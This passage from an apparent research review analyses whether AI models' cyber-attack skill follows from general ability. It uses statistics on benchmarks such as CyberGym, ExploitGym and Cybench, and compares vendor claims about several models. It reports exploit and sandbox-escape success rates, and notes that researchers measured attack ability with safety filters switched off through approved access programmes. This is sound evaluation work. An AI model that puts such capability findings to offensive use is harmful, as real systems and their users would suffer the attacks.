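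The two sets of tasks are not equally hard as coding problems, however. Tasks in the ordinary benchmarks often involve a small part of a program, while a CyberGym agent has to trace a path from the program's entry point to the flaw. Models trained specifically for software engineering solved at most 2% of the CyberGym tasks, but this difference could explain the result just as well as a lack of security knowledge could.

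The projects in CyberGym could supply better pairs, because their developers have fixed many ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. An agent could receive a description of an ordinary bug and write an input that gives different results in the old and fixed versions. The programming language, source code and input format would be the same as in the vulnerability task. Evaluators would still have to match how hard the two bugs are to reach, perhaps by timing programmers who have no security training.

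### A two-by-two example

To learn whether knowledge and general competence reinforce each other, evaluators have to vary both. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts in each of four conditions, with these invented results.

| | Ordinary scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge sheet | 10% | 25% |
| Knowledge sheet | 20% | 60% |

The sheet alone adds 10 percentage points and the scaffold alone adds 15. With both, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, compared with the 35% it would reach if the two gains added up. Statisticians call the extra 25 points the interaction.

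Percentage points are only one way to measure a gain. On the S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to models' scores, the same increase in ability adds few points when the success rate is near 0% or 100%, and many when it is near 50%. The logistic scale allows for this by using odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds in the four conditions are:

- neither addition: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
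- knowledge sheet only: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- better scaffold only: 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333
- both: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

With the ordinary scaffold, the sheet multiplies the odds of success by 0.25 / 0.111, or 2.25. With the better scaffold, it multiplies them by 1.5 / 0.333, or 4.5. The second factor is twice the first, so the interaction on this scale is an odds ratio of 2. Without an interaction, the sheet would have multiplied the odds by 2.25 with the better scaffold too, raising them to 0.75, which is a success rate of 43%. So 8 of the 25 extra points come from the shape of the curve.

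With slightly different numbers, the direction of the effect can depend on the scale. Suppose the agent had succeeded 40% of the time with both additions. That is 5 points more than adding the separate gains would predict, but less than the 43% expected on the logistic scale. An evaluator using percentage points could report that knowledge and scaffold reinforce each other, while one using the logistic scale could report from the same data that each partly replaces the other.

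The choice of scale can also affect whether a result looks like chance. If the 400 attempts in the original example are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 9 to 41 percentage points, which excludes zero. On the logistic scale, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.5, which includes 1, the value for no interaction.

The right scale depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how many more attacks would succeed needs percentage points. A researcher who wants to know how two abilities combine needs a theory of how ability affects the chance of success, and the logistic curve is one such theory. Another is that the agent must know the weakness and then carry out the attack, and that these two steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The sheet doubles the success rate and the scaffold multiplies it by 2.5, so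 under this theory the agent should succeed 50% of the time with both.

Two real experiments have this two-by-two form. One is Ji and colleagues' test of CTFAgent, in which retrieval multiplied the odds of success by about 2.4 in the baseline environment and 1.9 in the better one. Retrieval therefore helped less in the better environment on the logistic scale, and it also added fewer solved tasks there. Each task was attempted only once, so this negative interaction could be chance.

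Yu and colleagues compared two agents on all 70 of their vulnerabilities, using Gemini 3 Pro. Adding the knowledge base raised the number of vulnerabilities exploited from 43 to 57 for Hexstrike-AI and from 39 to 54 for CyberStrikeAI. The gains were similar in both number (14 and 15) and odds (factors of about 2.8 and 2.7), so neither scale shows any sign of an interaction. But both scaffolds were built for security work and performed similarly without the knowledge base, so this was a weak test of whether a much better scaffold makes knowledge more useful.

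### Refusals, memory and effort

A model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that can't. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and ability separately. They gave eight models 20 simple, vulnerable websites at a local address, then put the same pages behind the addresses of real public websites. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the tasks with public addresses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%.

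Jones and colleagues multiply a model's success rate at the local address by the share of tasks it did not refuse at the public address. The resulting "utility" score was 13% for Opus 4.5 and 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the refusals, both models have a success rate of roughly 85%. Anyone who saw only the utility score might have concluded that Gemini was far better at attacking websites.

Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the tasks but had a utility score of 2%. Jones and colleagues attribute its failures, and those of Nova 2 Lite, to weak general agentic competence rather than a lack of security knowledge, citing badly formed tool calls and runs that ended too soon. These errors show that the models were poor agents, but not how much they knew about security.

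Refusals can distort an experiment even when the model stays the same. A sheet that describes a vulnerability in detail may make a model more likely to refuse, and the knowledge would then appear to hurt performance. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned on OpenAI's default safety filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters blocked 88% of its attempts before it used any tools. They obtained their main results through access programmes that turn such filters off for approved researchers. Even then, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 23 times, because turning off a filter does not undo a model's safety training. Evaluators can at least count the refusals in each condition and report them separately.

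Contamination is a particular problem when a hint reminds the model of its training data. If that data described a vulnerability, the CVE number alone may be enough for the model to recall the published exploit, and the evaluator may mistake recall for skill. Using recent targets, as Cybench does, reduces this risk. For SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues chose 12 attacks reported after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. Wang, Shi and colleagues added 139 more recent vulnerabilities to CyberGym and found no strong effect of contamination.

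Lee and Brumley's grader instead rearranges the program's memory and repeats each check, so an exploit that uses memory addresses copied from a published exploit will fail. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit for those addresses.

Weak elicitation can make almost any addition look valuable. If an agent tends to give up early, a knowledge sheet may help simply by prompting it to continue. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable.

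Time limits also affect models unequally. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits after 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding to its total well after two hours. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead, because a time limit penalises models that respond slowly. Before adding security knowledge, evaluators should improve the baseline agent until more effort no longer raises its score. If the score never levels off, they can compare the conditions at several budgets.

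The hardest problem to remove is that a hint can reveal both the fact and the plan. In the shared-prime task, an agent given only the fact about common primes will probably go on to compare the keys. An instruction to compare the keys before attacking each one gives the plan, but it also suggests that the keys have something in common. Evaluators can prepare one sheet with only facts, one with only a plan and one with both, and compare each with a sheet of the same length on an unrelated subject. For some tasks, perhaps including the shared-prime task, no wording will separate the fact from the plan, and evaluators should leave those tasks out of the comparison.

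### What partial credit adds

A hint may help an agent a great deal without getting it to the end of a task, and a pass-or-fail score would miss the improvement. In preliminary tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent gained full control of any of the ten machines, so every agent would have scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring. The tests also gave credit for checkpoints, such as finding a password or logging in for the first time, and the models' average scores on these ranged from 5% to 35%.

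Scoring an agent by checkpoints requires judging whether it reached each one. Pairs of human raters had an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. When one language model summarised the logs and another graded the summaries, their agreement with the humans was 0.72. When a different model wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance regardless of which model graded them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from published solutions, so an agent that found another valid route could lose credit, though they saw no such case.

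Lee and Brumley use a program, rather than human or AI judges, to check 16 capabilities, which are grouped into levels. The table shows on how many of the 41 V8 flaws each model reached each level without coaching. An exploit component is a reusable ability, such as reading a chosen part of memory. The sandbox is a protected area that limits the damage a flaw in V8 can do.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Built a component inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
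|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the last column counted, every model except Mythos Preview would score zero, including the three that Lee and Brumley tested but the table omits. The other columns show that these models fail at different points. Kimi K2.6 can trigger flaws but can't build on them, while Claude Opus 4.7 gets as far as the sandbox. The ranking also changes from level to level. GPT-5.5 triggered more flaws than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini built components for more of them.

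Partial credit shows where an agent stopped, but not why. Lee and Brumley think limited reasoning stopped most models at the sandbox, because the agents had widely varying numbers of turns left. Those unused turns do suggest that allowing more wouldn't have helped much. But an agent might also stop early because it knew no way past the sandbox, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that agents in ExploitGym escaped it using known techniques. Evaluators could test whether missing knowledge was the obstacle by giving a model a reference on those techniques, using only flaws for which it had already built a component, and counting how many more times it got past the sandbox.

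## Do general benchmark scores predict cyber performance?

Few experiments so far have varied one ability at a time, but testers have scored many models on both general and cyber benchmarks. If cyber skill follows from general competence, the models that do best in science, mathematics and coding should also do best at hacking. Finding this pattern would not prove the link, however, because language models have been improving at almost everything at once.

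### One factor behind many scores

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, all lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, which is 81% when r is 0.9.

Factor analysis extends this idea to many benchmarks. The simplest version assumes that each model has a single hidden ability, g, and that its score on benchmark i, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

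zᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

The loading λᵢ is the correlation between benchmark i and the hidden ability, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should give a correlation of 0.72.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with random data, and it supported only one. That factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

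These figures imply a typical loading of about 0.87, the square root of 0.75, so two typical benchmarks should correlate at about 0.75. But a benchmark with a loading of 0.76 has 42% of its variance unexplained by the shared factor, and some of that could come from a specific skill that the other benchmarks don't test.

Scores on one of Haznitrama and colleagues' own tests, in which a model completes a visual pattern, seem largely unrelated to the general factor. Their correlation with the average of the general benchmarks was only 0.09. Their correlation with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, was 0.87, though only six models had taken both tests. Scores on a hacking test could in principle also be largely unrelated to the general factor.

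Even a dominant factor may not be an ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at most things, so scores on different benchmarks correlate even if the abilities behind them are separate. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and each ability affects the scores. It removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity.

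*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes a leading theory of human cognition in which a general factor makes reasoning and memory correlate, but the two are still different abilities. Similarly, a high correlation between general and cyber scores would not make security knowledge a form of general competence.

### Item response theory

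Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response theory uses the answers to individual questions or tasks, which psychologists call items. Its most common form for right-or-wrong items is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2.

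This is the S-shaped curve from ADeLe with different letters. Unlike ADeLe, item response theory needs no advance ratings of what makes an item hard, because it estimates difficulty and ability together from successes and failures. θ therefore measures whatever the items have in common. For a set of hacking tasks, that may include coding and persistence as well as security knowledge.

The method can place models on one scale even if they attempted different items, as long as enough items overlap. But each fit has its own zero and unit, so a model with an ability of 1.5 in mathematics and 1.2 in cyber is not necessarily better at mathematics.

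### Do differently named benchmarks measure different things?

If cyber tests measure something distinct, models should rank more similarly on two cyber tests than on a cyber test and a mathematics test. Social scientists call agreement between tests of the same concept convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different concepts discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked 56 capability and safety benchmarks for both properties, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure.

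The benchmarks did not show knowledge and reasoning to be separate abilities. Models' rankings on a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely as their rankings on two benchmarks of the same type. Desai and colleagues then fitted a simple item response theory model to each pair of benchmarks, first giving each language model one ability and then two. They compared how well each version distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data held back from the fit, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning improved the result by only 0.011, slightly less than the 0.016 gain from fitting separate abilities to two reasoning benchmarks.

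The method can detect a large difference. It gained 0.062 from using separate abilities for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

Desai and colleagues tested only tasks that a model answers in a single response, so their result doesn't cover agents. They also didn't control for general ability. Their open-weight models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide would make almost any two capability tests correlate. Their benchmarks also tested general knowledge, which may be harder to separate from reasoning than knowledge of a password-cracking tool's options.

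They also found that, in a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Security exams may therefore correlate with other multiple-choice exams partly because of their format, and CTF benchmarks may correlate with other command-line tests for the same reason. The difference in format between exams and CTFs may also help explain why exam scores poorly predicted Cybench scores in CAIBench.

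### Newer models improve at everything

Release date can produce a correlation in the same way as model size. Suppose that general and cyber scores correlate at 0.9 across a group of models, and that each correlates with release date at 0.85. These numbers are invented. The partial correlation measures what remains after removing the part of each score that release date predicts:

r = (0.9 − 0.85 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.1775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.64

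General scores account for 81% of the variation in cyber scores, and for 41% of the variation that release date leaves unexplained. If each score had correlated with release date at 0.95, the partial correlation would have been about −0.03, and general scores would have added almost nothing to a prediction based on release date.

A regulator who wants early warning can use the correlation without correcting for release date, as long as general and cyber scores keep rising together. A company choosing between two models released in the same month needs the corrected correlation. For a researcher studying what causes cyber performance, the correction may remove too much. If newer models hack better because they reason better, release date is partly a proxy for reasoning, and correcting for it removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

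### Science, coding and cyber scores for the same models

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, provides data for a real version of this calculation. It mainly examines whether the logs of solved tasks still show differences between models once a benchmark is saturated. To do this, the researchers fitted item response models separately to science, mathematics, coding and cyber items, allowing for guessing on multiple-choice questions. The cyber items were 39 tasks from Cybench and 78 from InterCode-CTF.

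The study lists science, coding and cyber abilities for 23 models released between early 2025 and early 2026. The table shows the correlations calculated from those abilities.

| Models | Science and cyber | Coding and cyber |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Early 2025 (7 models) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Late 2025 (8 models) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Early 2026 (8 models) | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Across all 23 models, science ability predicts cyber ability almost as well as coding ability does. Much of the correlation comes from progress over time. If we measure each model's abilities relative to the average for its half-year, the correlation with cyber ability falls to 0.64 for science and 0.68 for coding. General scores still help predict cyber ability among models of the same age, but less than the overall correlations suggest.

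Among the newest models, science ability barely predicts cyber ability, while coding ability still predicts it fairly well. However, eight models are too few to establish this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with cyber ability runs from about −0.67 to 0.73 for science and from −0.08 to 0.93 for coding. The newest models also have similar science abilities, between 1.22 and 1.76, so measurement error can hide a real correlation.

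The logs are further evidence that coding is the better predictor of cyber performance. The researchers gave a language model pairs of correct solutions to the same task and asked which had come from the more capable model. They then converted these judgements into predictions of ability on harder tasks, using earlier models of known ability. The table shows how well logs from each field predicted cyber ability.

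| Logs used to predict cyber ability | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.26 |
| Coding | 0.33 |
| Science | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 1.16 |
| None (average of the earlier models) | 1.39 |

Logs of a model solving coding tasks predicted its cyber ability nearly as well as logs of it solving cyber tasks. Predictions from science and mathematics logs were not significantly better than using the average of the earlier models. In a smaller set of logs, hiding the tool calls and their results raised the prediction error for cyber from 0.20 to 0.79 but hardly changed it for coding.

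Scores on coding and cyber tasks may correlate because both depend on general agentic competence. In both, an agent uses a command line, reads error messages and keeps working over many turns, while most science questions require only an answer. But coding and cyber tasks are therefore also similar in format, and Desai and colleagues found that similar formats can produce agreement between benchmarks meant to measure different things. The two explanations overlap because handling a command line is part of general agentic competence.

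The agreement might also be weaker on newer cyber tests, because InterCode-CTF contains many basic tasks, while an attack on a browser engine depends much more on specialised knowledge. The 23 models are all open-weight, so the table can't show how closely the two abilities correlate among the strongest closed models.

### An index of cyber scores

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses harder tests and includes closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a general index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It adapted the index's method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks to produce a Cyber-ECI.

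| Type of test | Benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|
| CTF tasks | Cybench, InterCode-CTF, AISI's tasks at four levels, OpenAI's selection from NYU CTF Bench |
| Triggering or exploiting a described flaw | CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | CVE-Bench without descriptions, SCONE-bench |
| Website exploits | A private test from the security company XBOW |
| Long operations | AISI's ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench |
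| Defence | CTI-REALM |
| Writing shell commands | NL2Bash |

CTI-REALM, from Microsoft, tests whether a model can turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. NL2Bash tests whether it can translate English into shell commands, which system administrators do every day. Lyptus Research ran NL2Bash and InterCode-CTF as part of its work on cyber time horizons. Because the index includes NL2Bash, it counts some general competence directly as cyber skill.

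Epoch AI made several adjustments to combine the scores. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow the kind of exploit that the test demands, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's score for 157 successes from 17% to 27%. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. The scores are still not fully comparable, because some count a single attempt, while those on OpenAI's ranges count a success in any of 16 attempts.

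The version of Mythos Preview released to selected partners in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its scores on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges.

Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with earlier cyber scores, so this lead could reflect an equally large jump in coding and reasoning rather than a gain in cyber skill separate from general competence. To find a separate gain, someone would have to predict each model's Cyber-ECI from its general index and check whether Mythos Preview scored higher than predicted. Such a gain would be harder to detect because the two indices overlap in content.

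Anyone comparing general and cyber scores would also have to take both from the same version of each model. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, and some published results come from that version. Pairing its cyber scores with the April version's general scores would make the model's cyber skill seem to lag behind its general ability.

A single cyber index can also combine abilities that improve independently. Most of the index's benchmarks test exploits, and Epoch AI found much less clear evidence of a jump in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence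 that it searched better than earlier tools. Those tools may already have found most of curl's flaws, so curl is a hard test for any new model.

### Time horizons in cyber and software

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of skill using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. This works like item response theory, with human working time in place of difficulty. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

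In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. METR, a non-profit that tests models, measures time horizons for software tasks. AISI fitted METR's data for the same success rate and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

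The two rates are hard to tell apart. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.2 months grows about 7.2-fold. But AISI's cyber estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, and that range includes the software figure. AISI and METR also tested slightly different sets of models.

We would expect similar rates if cyber skill follows from general competence, but they are weak evidence that it does. The logarithms of any two quantities that grow at steady rates over the same period will correlate almost perfectly, whatever causes the growth. For example, developers could have been adding security material to their training data at about the same pace as they improved coding.

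A model that departs from only one of the two trends would be more informative. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded AISI's earlier cyber trend. When AISI added Mythos Preview to the software data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. Cyber skill may have moved ahead of software skill, but one new model has limited influence on a trend fitted to several, and the cyber estimates for these models are very uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't tell from them where it would start to fail.

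The token limit also affects the comparison. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI also found on its ranges that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. A fixed limit therefore holds back new models more than old ones and probably makes cyber progress look slower. Unless the software tests restrict models to the same degree, a half-month difference between the two doubling times could come entirely from the limits.

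### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

A large gain on a cyber test may not reflect security skill alone, even if general scores rise only slightly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular gives no general scores for either model, so its results alone can't show that cyber skill rose faster than general competence.

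Even if the general index had barely moved, that would not settle the question. Going from 34 to 86 solved challenges multiplies the odds of success by about 3.5. The table shows how the same gain in ability would change a general test score, depending on the older model's score. It assumes, for simplicity, that all the challenges are equally hard and that the general test's items distinguish between models just as sharply.

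| Test | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (actual results) | 15% | 38% | 23 |
| General test, older model at 50% | 50% | 78% | 28 |
| General test, older model at 90% | 90% | 97% | 7 |
| General test, older model at 98% | 98% | 99.4% | 1.4 |

An index of general competence that relied on nearly saturated tests would rise very little even if general competence had improved as much as cyber skill. Indices based on item response theory reduce this problem, but only if they include questions hard enough to separate the newest models. Their units are also arbitrary, so a rise of two points is hard to interpret without knowing how many points usually separate one generation of models from the next.

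Astra's cyber results improved unevenly across security skills. On Irregular's tests of single skills, its average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In evasion, it was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. If a single ability determined performance on all these tests, evasion should have improved by more than one point, because 51% left plenty of room for improvement.

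The average evasion score may have stayed flat because evasion depends on knowledge of how defenders detect intrusions, which better coding and reasoning would not supply. A few tasks that are far too hard for both models could also keep the average flat, even if the models' abilities differed considerably. The three groups contain only 22 challenges, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded on every attempt outside evasion, so both unsolved challenges must have been evasion tasks. Irregular would need evasion tasks of intermediate difficulty to tell whether Astra had improved.

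### Estimating knowledge and reasoning separately

All these comparisons use scores that mix knowledge with general competence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge and reasoning separately and tested how well each predicted success. Their agents did scientific work, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra or planning how to synthesise it. They combined three models with two scaffolds in eight fields and collected more than 25,000 runs.

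They first wrote diagnostic questions for each field, some testing the knowledge its tasks require and others testing the reasoning. From the answers, they used item response theory to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning abilities in each field. They then fitted a second statistical model to predict whether an agent would complete a task. Its inputs were the two abilities, the field, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and a setting for how much detail the agent received or gave.

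Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this second statistical model explained, the combination of field and task breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Everything else, including knowledge, accounted for about 27%. In two of the fields, however, two of the three language models effectively lacked the knowledge they needed. An average across fields can therefore make knowledge seem unimportant even where lacking it stops an agent completely.

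With only three models, it is hard to separate reasoning from other differences between them. The same 41.4% share is attributed to the base model in the paper's abstract and to reasoning ability in its results section. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o and probably better in ways that neither set of diagnostic questions measures, so the share attributed to reasoning could include the effects of those other improvements.

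The scaffold's small share also depends on which scaffolds the researchers compared. Both were simple tool-calling loops, whereas in the Cyber Model Arena, switching between complete coding agents could make a large difference.

None of the eight fields was in security. A security version could measure knowledge with questions like those in CTFKnow, and reasoning with puzzles about invented systems that supply all the necessary facts. It would need many more than three models, including some with similar age and general ability but different security knowledge. Such models are hard to find among ordinary releases.

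## What changes when security training is added or removed?

Developers can train a copy of a general model further on security tasks, or try to remove its security knowledge, and then compare the copy with the original. Ordinary releases rarely provide such pairs. If cyber skill follows from general competence, neither change should affect it much.

### The by-product claim

Both AISI and Anthropic have described cyber skill as a by-product of general progress. AISI did so after testing GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model that was the second, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees these skills increasingly emerging from better autonomy and programming rather than from explicit training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*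 reports a more cautious version, that if cyber skill is emerging in this way, further increases could follow quickly.

AISI's tests support only the cautious version, because they measure what a finished model can do, not how its developer trained it. Two developers produced models of similar cyber skill within weeks of each other. This could be because both had improved their models' coding and reasoning, or because both had added security tasks to the training.

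Anthropic knows how it trained its own models, so its statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security is better evidence, although outsiders can't check it. Carlini and colleagues report a large improvement over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. In a separate test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of a program ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

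Anthropic also reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many general benchmarks. Cyber and general skill therefore rose together, as expected under the by-product claim. But the two models differ in many ways, and the scores are not enough to determine which difference produced the exploits.

The word "explicitly" does not rule out security knowledge that the model picked up from ordinary training. Anthropic trains its models partly on the public web, which contains many vulnerability reports and CTF write-ups. Ordinary coding practice includes fixing security bugs, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. The by-product claim could therefore describe Anthropic's intentions accurately even if Mythos Preview relies heavily on security knowledge.

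### General models without deliberate security training

Anthropic has made similar statements about two later models, whose results are easier to compare. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, so the model's cyber skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability." Anthropic gives the same explanation for Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill.

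The table compares these two models with Opus 5's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. OSS-Fuzz is an internal test in which a model has to find a flaw in a fully patched program, with no clues about the flaw, and start building an exploit. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that an earlier model found and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret.

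| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average capabilities shown (of 16) | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | not given | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets fully taken over | not given | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, complete exploits in 250 attempts | not given | 22 | 131 | 221 |
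| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

On ExploitBench, Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. If Anthropic's statements are accurate, deliberate security training can't explain that difference. This comparison supports the by-product claim better than the jump to Mythos Preview does, because Anthropic describes both models in the same way.

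Opus 5 also improved greatly on Opus 4.8, with odds of success about 11 times higher in the Firefox test. Part of that gain could come from contamination, since Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026 and Mozilla had fixed the flaws by early April. Anthropic reports large general gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, especially in coding, computer use and long office tasks.

The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with the claim that hacking skill is a by-product of general competence. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, so the two should be about equally good at hacking if the claim is right. But the odds of success in the Firefox test were about 7 times higher for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the next release, Mythos 5.1, also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on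 almost all the cyber tests in that document.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That explains the gap only if Mythos 5 did receive such training. But Anthropic had said that the skill of Mythos Preview, which scored only modestly below Mythos 5, came from general improvements. If Mythos 5 also had no security training, its lead over Opus 5 must come from something else, perhaps a general ability that the benchmarks measure badly. If it did have security training, the comparison suggests that such training matters a great deal for building exploits.

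Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results fit this conclusion. The Firefox results are weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities because the model receives the crashes at the start. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of Firefox attempts, close to 90.0% for Mythos 5, but partial progress means controlling a processor register, an early step in exploitation.

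The gap also depends on the kind of attack. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly protected company networks. It completed one range in 8 of 10 attempts. On another, which adds basic defences such as antivirus software, it reached step 22 of 23 at best, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

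One explanation is that network attacks depend mainly on planning and persistence, which Opus 5 has, while browser exploits depend on specialised knowledge or practice that it lacks. CyScenarioBench does not fit that explanation well, because it also tests long operations, and Mythos 5 did clearly better on it than Opus 5. But Anthropic used only nine of its challenges, so one or two could account for much of the difference.

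### GPT-5.5-Cyber and its disputed baseline

Comparing a model with a version that received extra security training avoids many of these problems, because both start from the same general ability. OpenAI has produced several such versions, but their published scores are hard to interpret because OpenAI changed more than the models' skill and reports name different models as the baseline.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a preview, which it had trained to refuse less often during approved security work. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race*, OpenAI did not intend the preview to perform much better than GPT-5.5 on cyber tests. The full version, released later, scored higher.

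| Test | Baseline | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Change in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | × 1.3 |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | × 1.9 |

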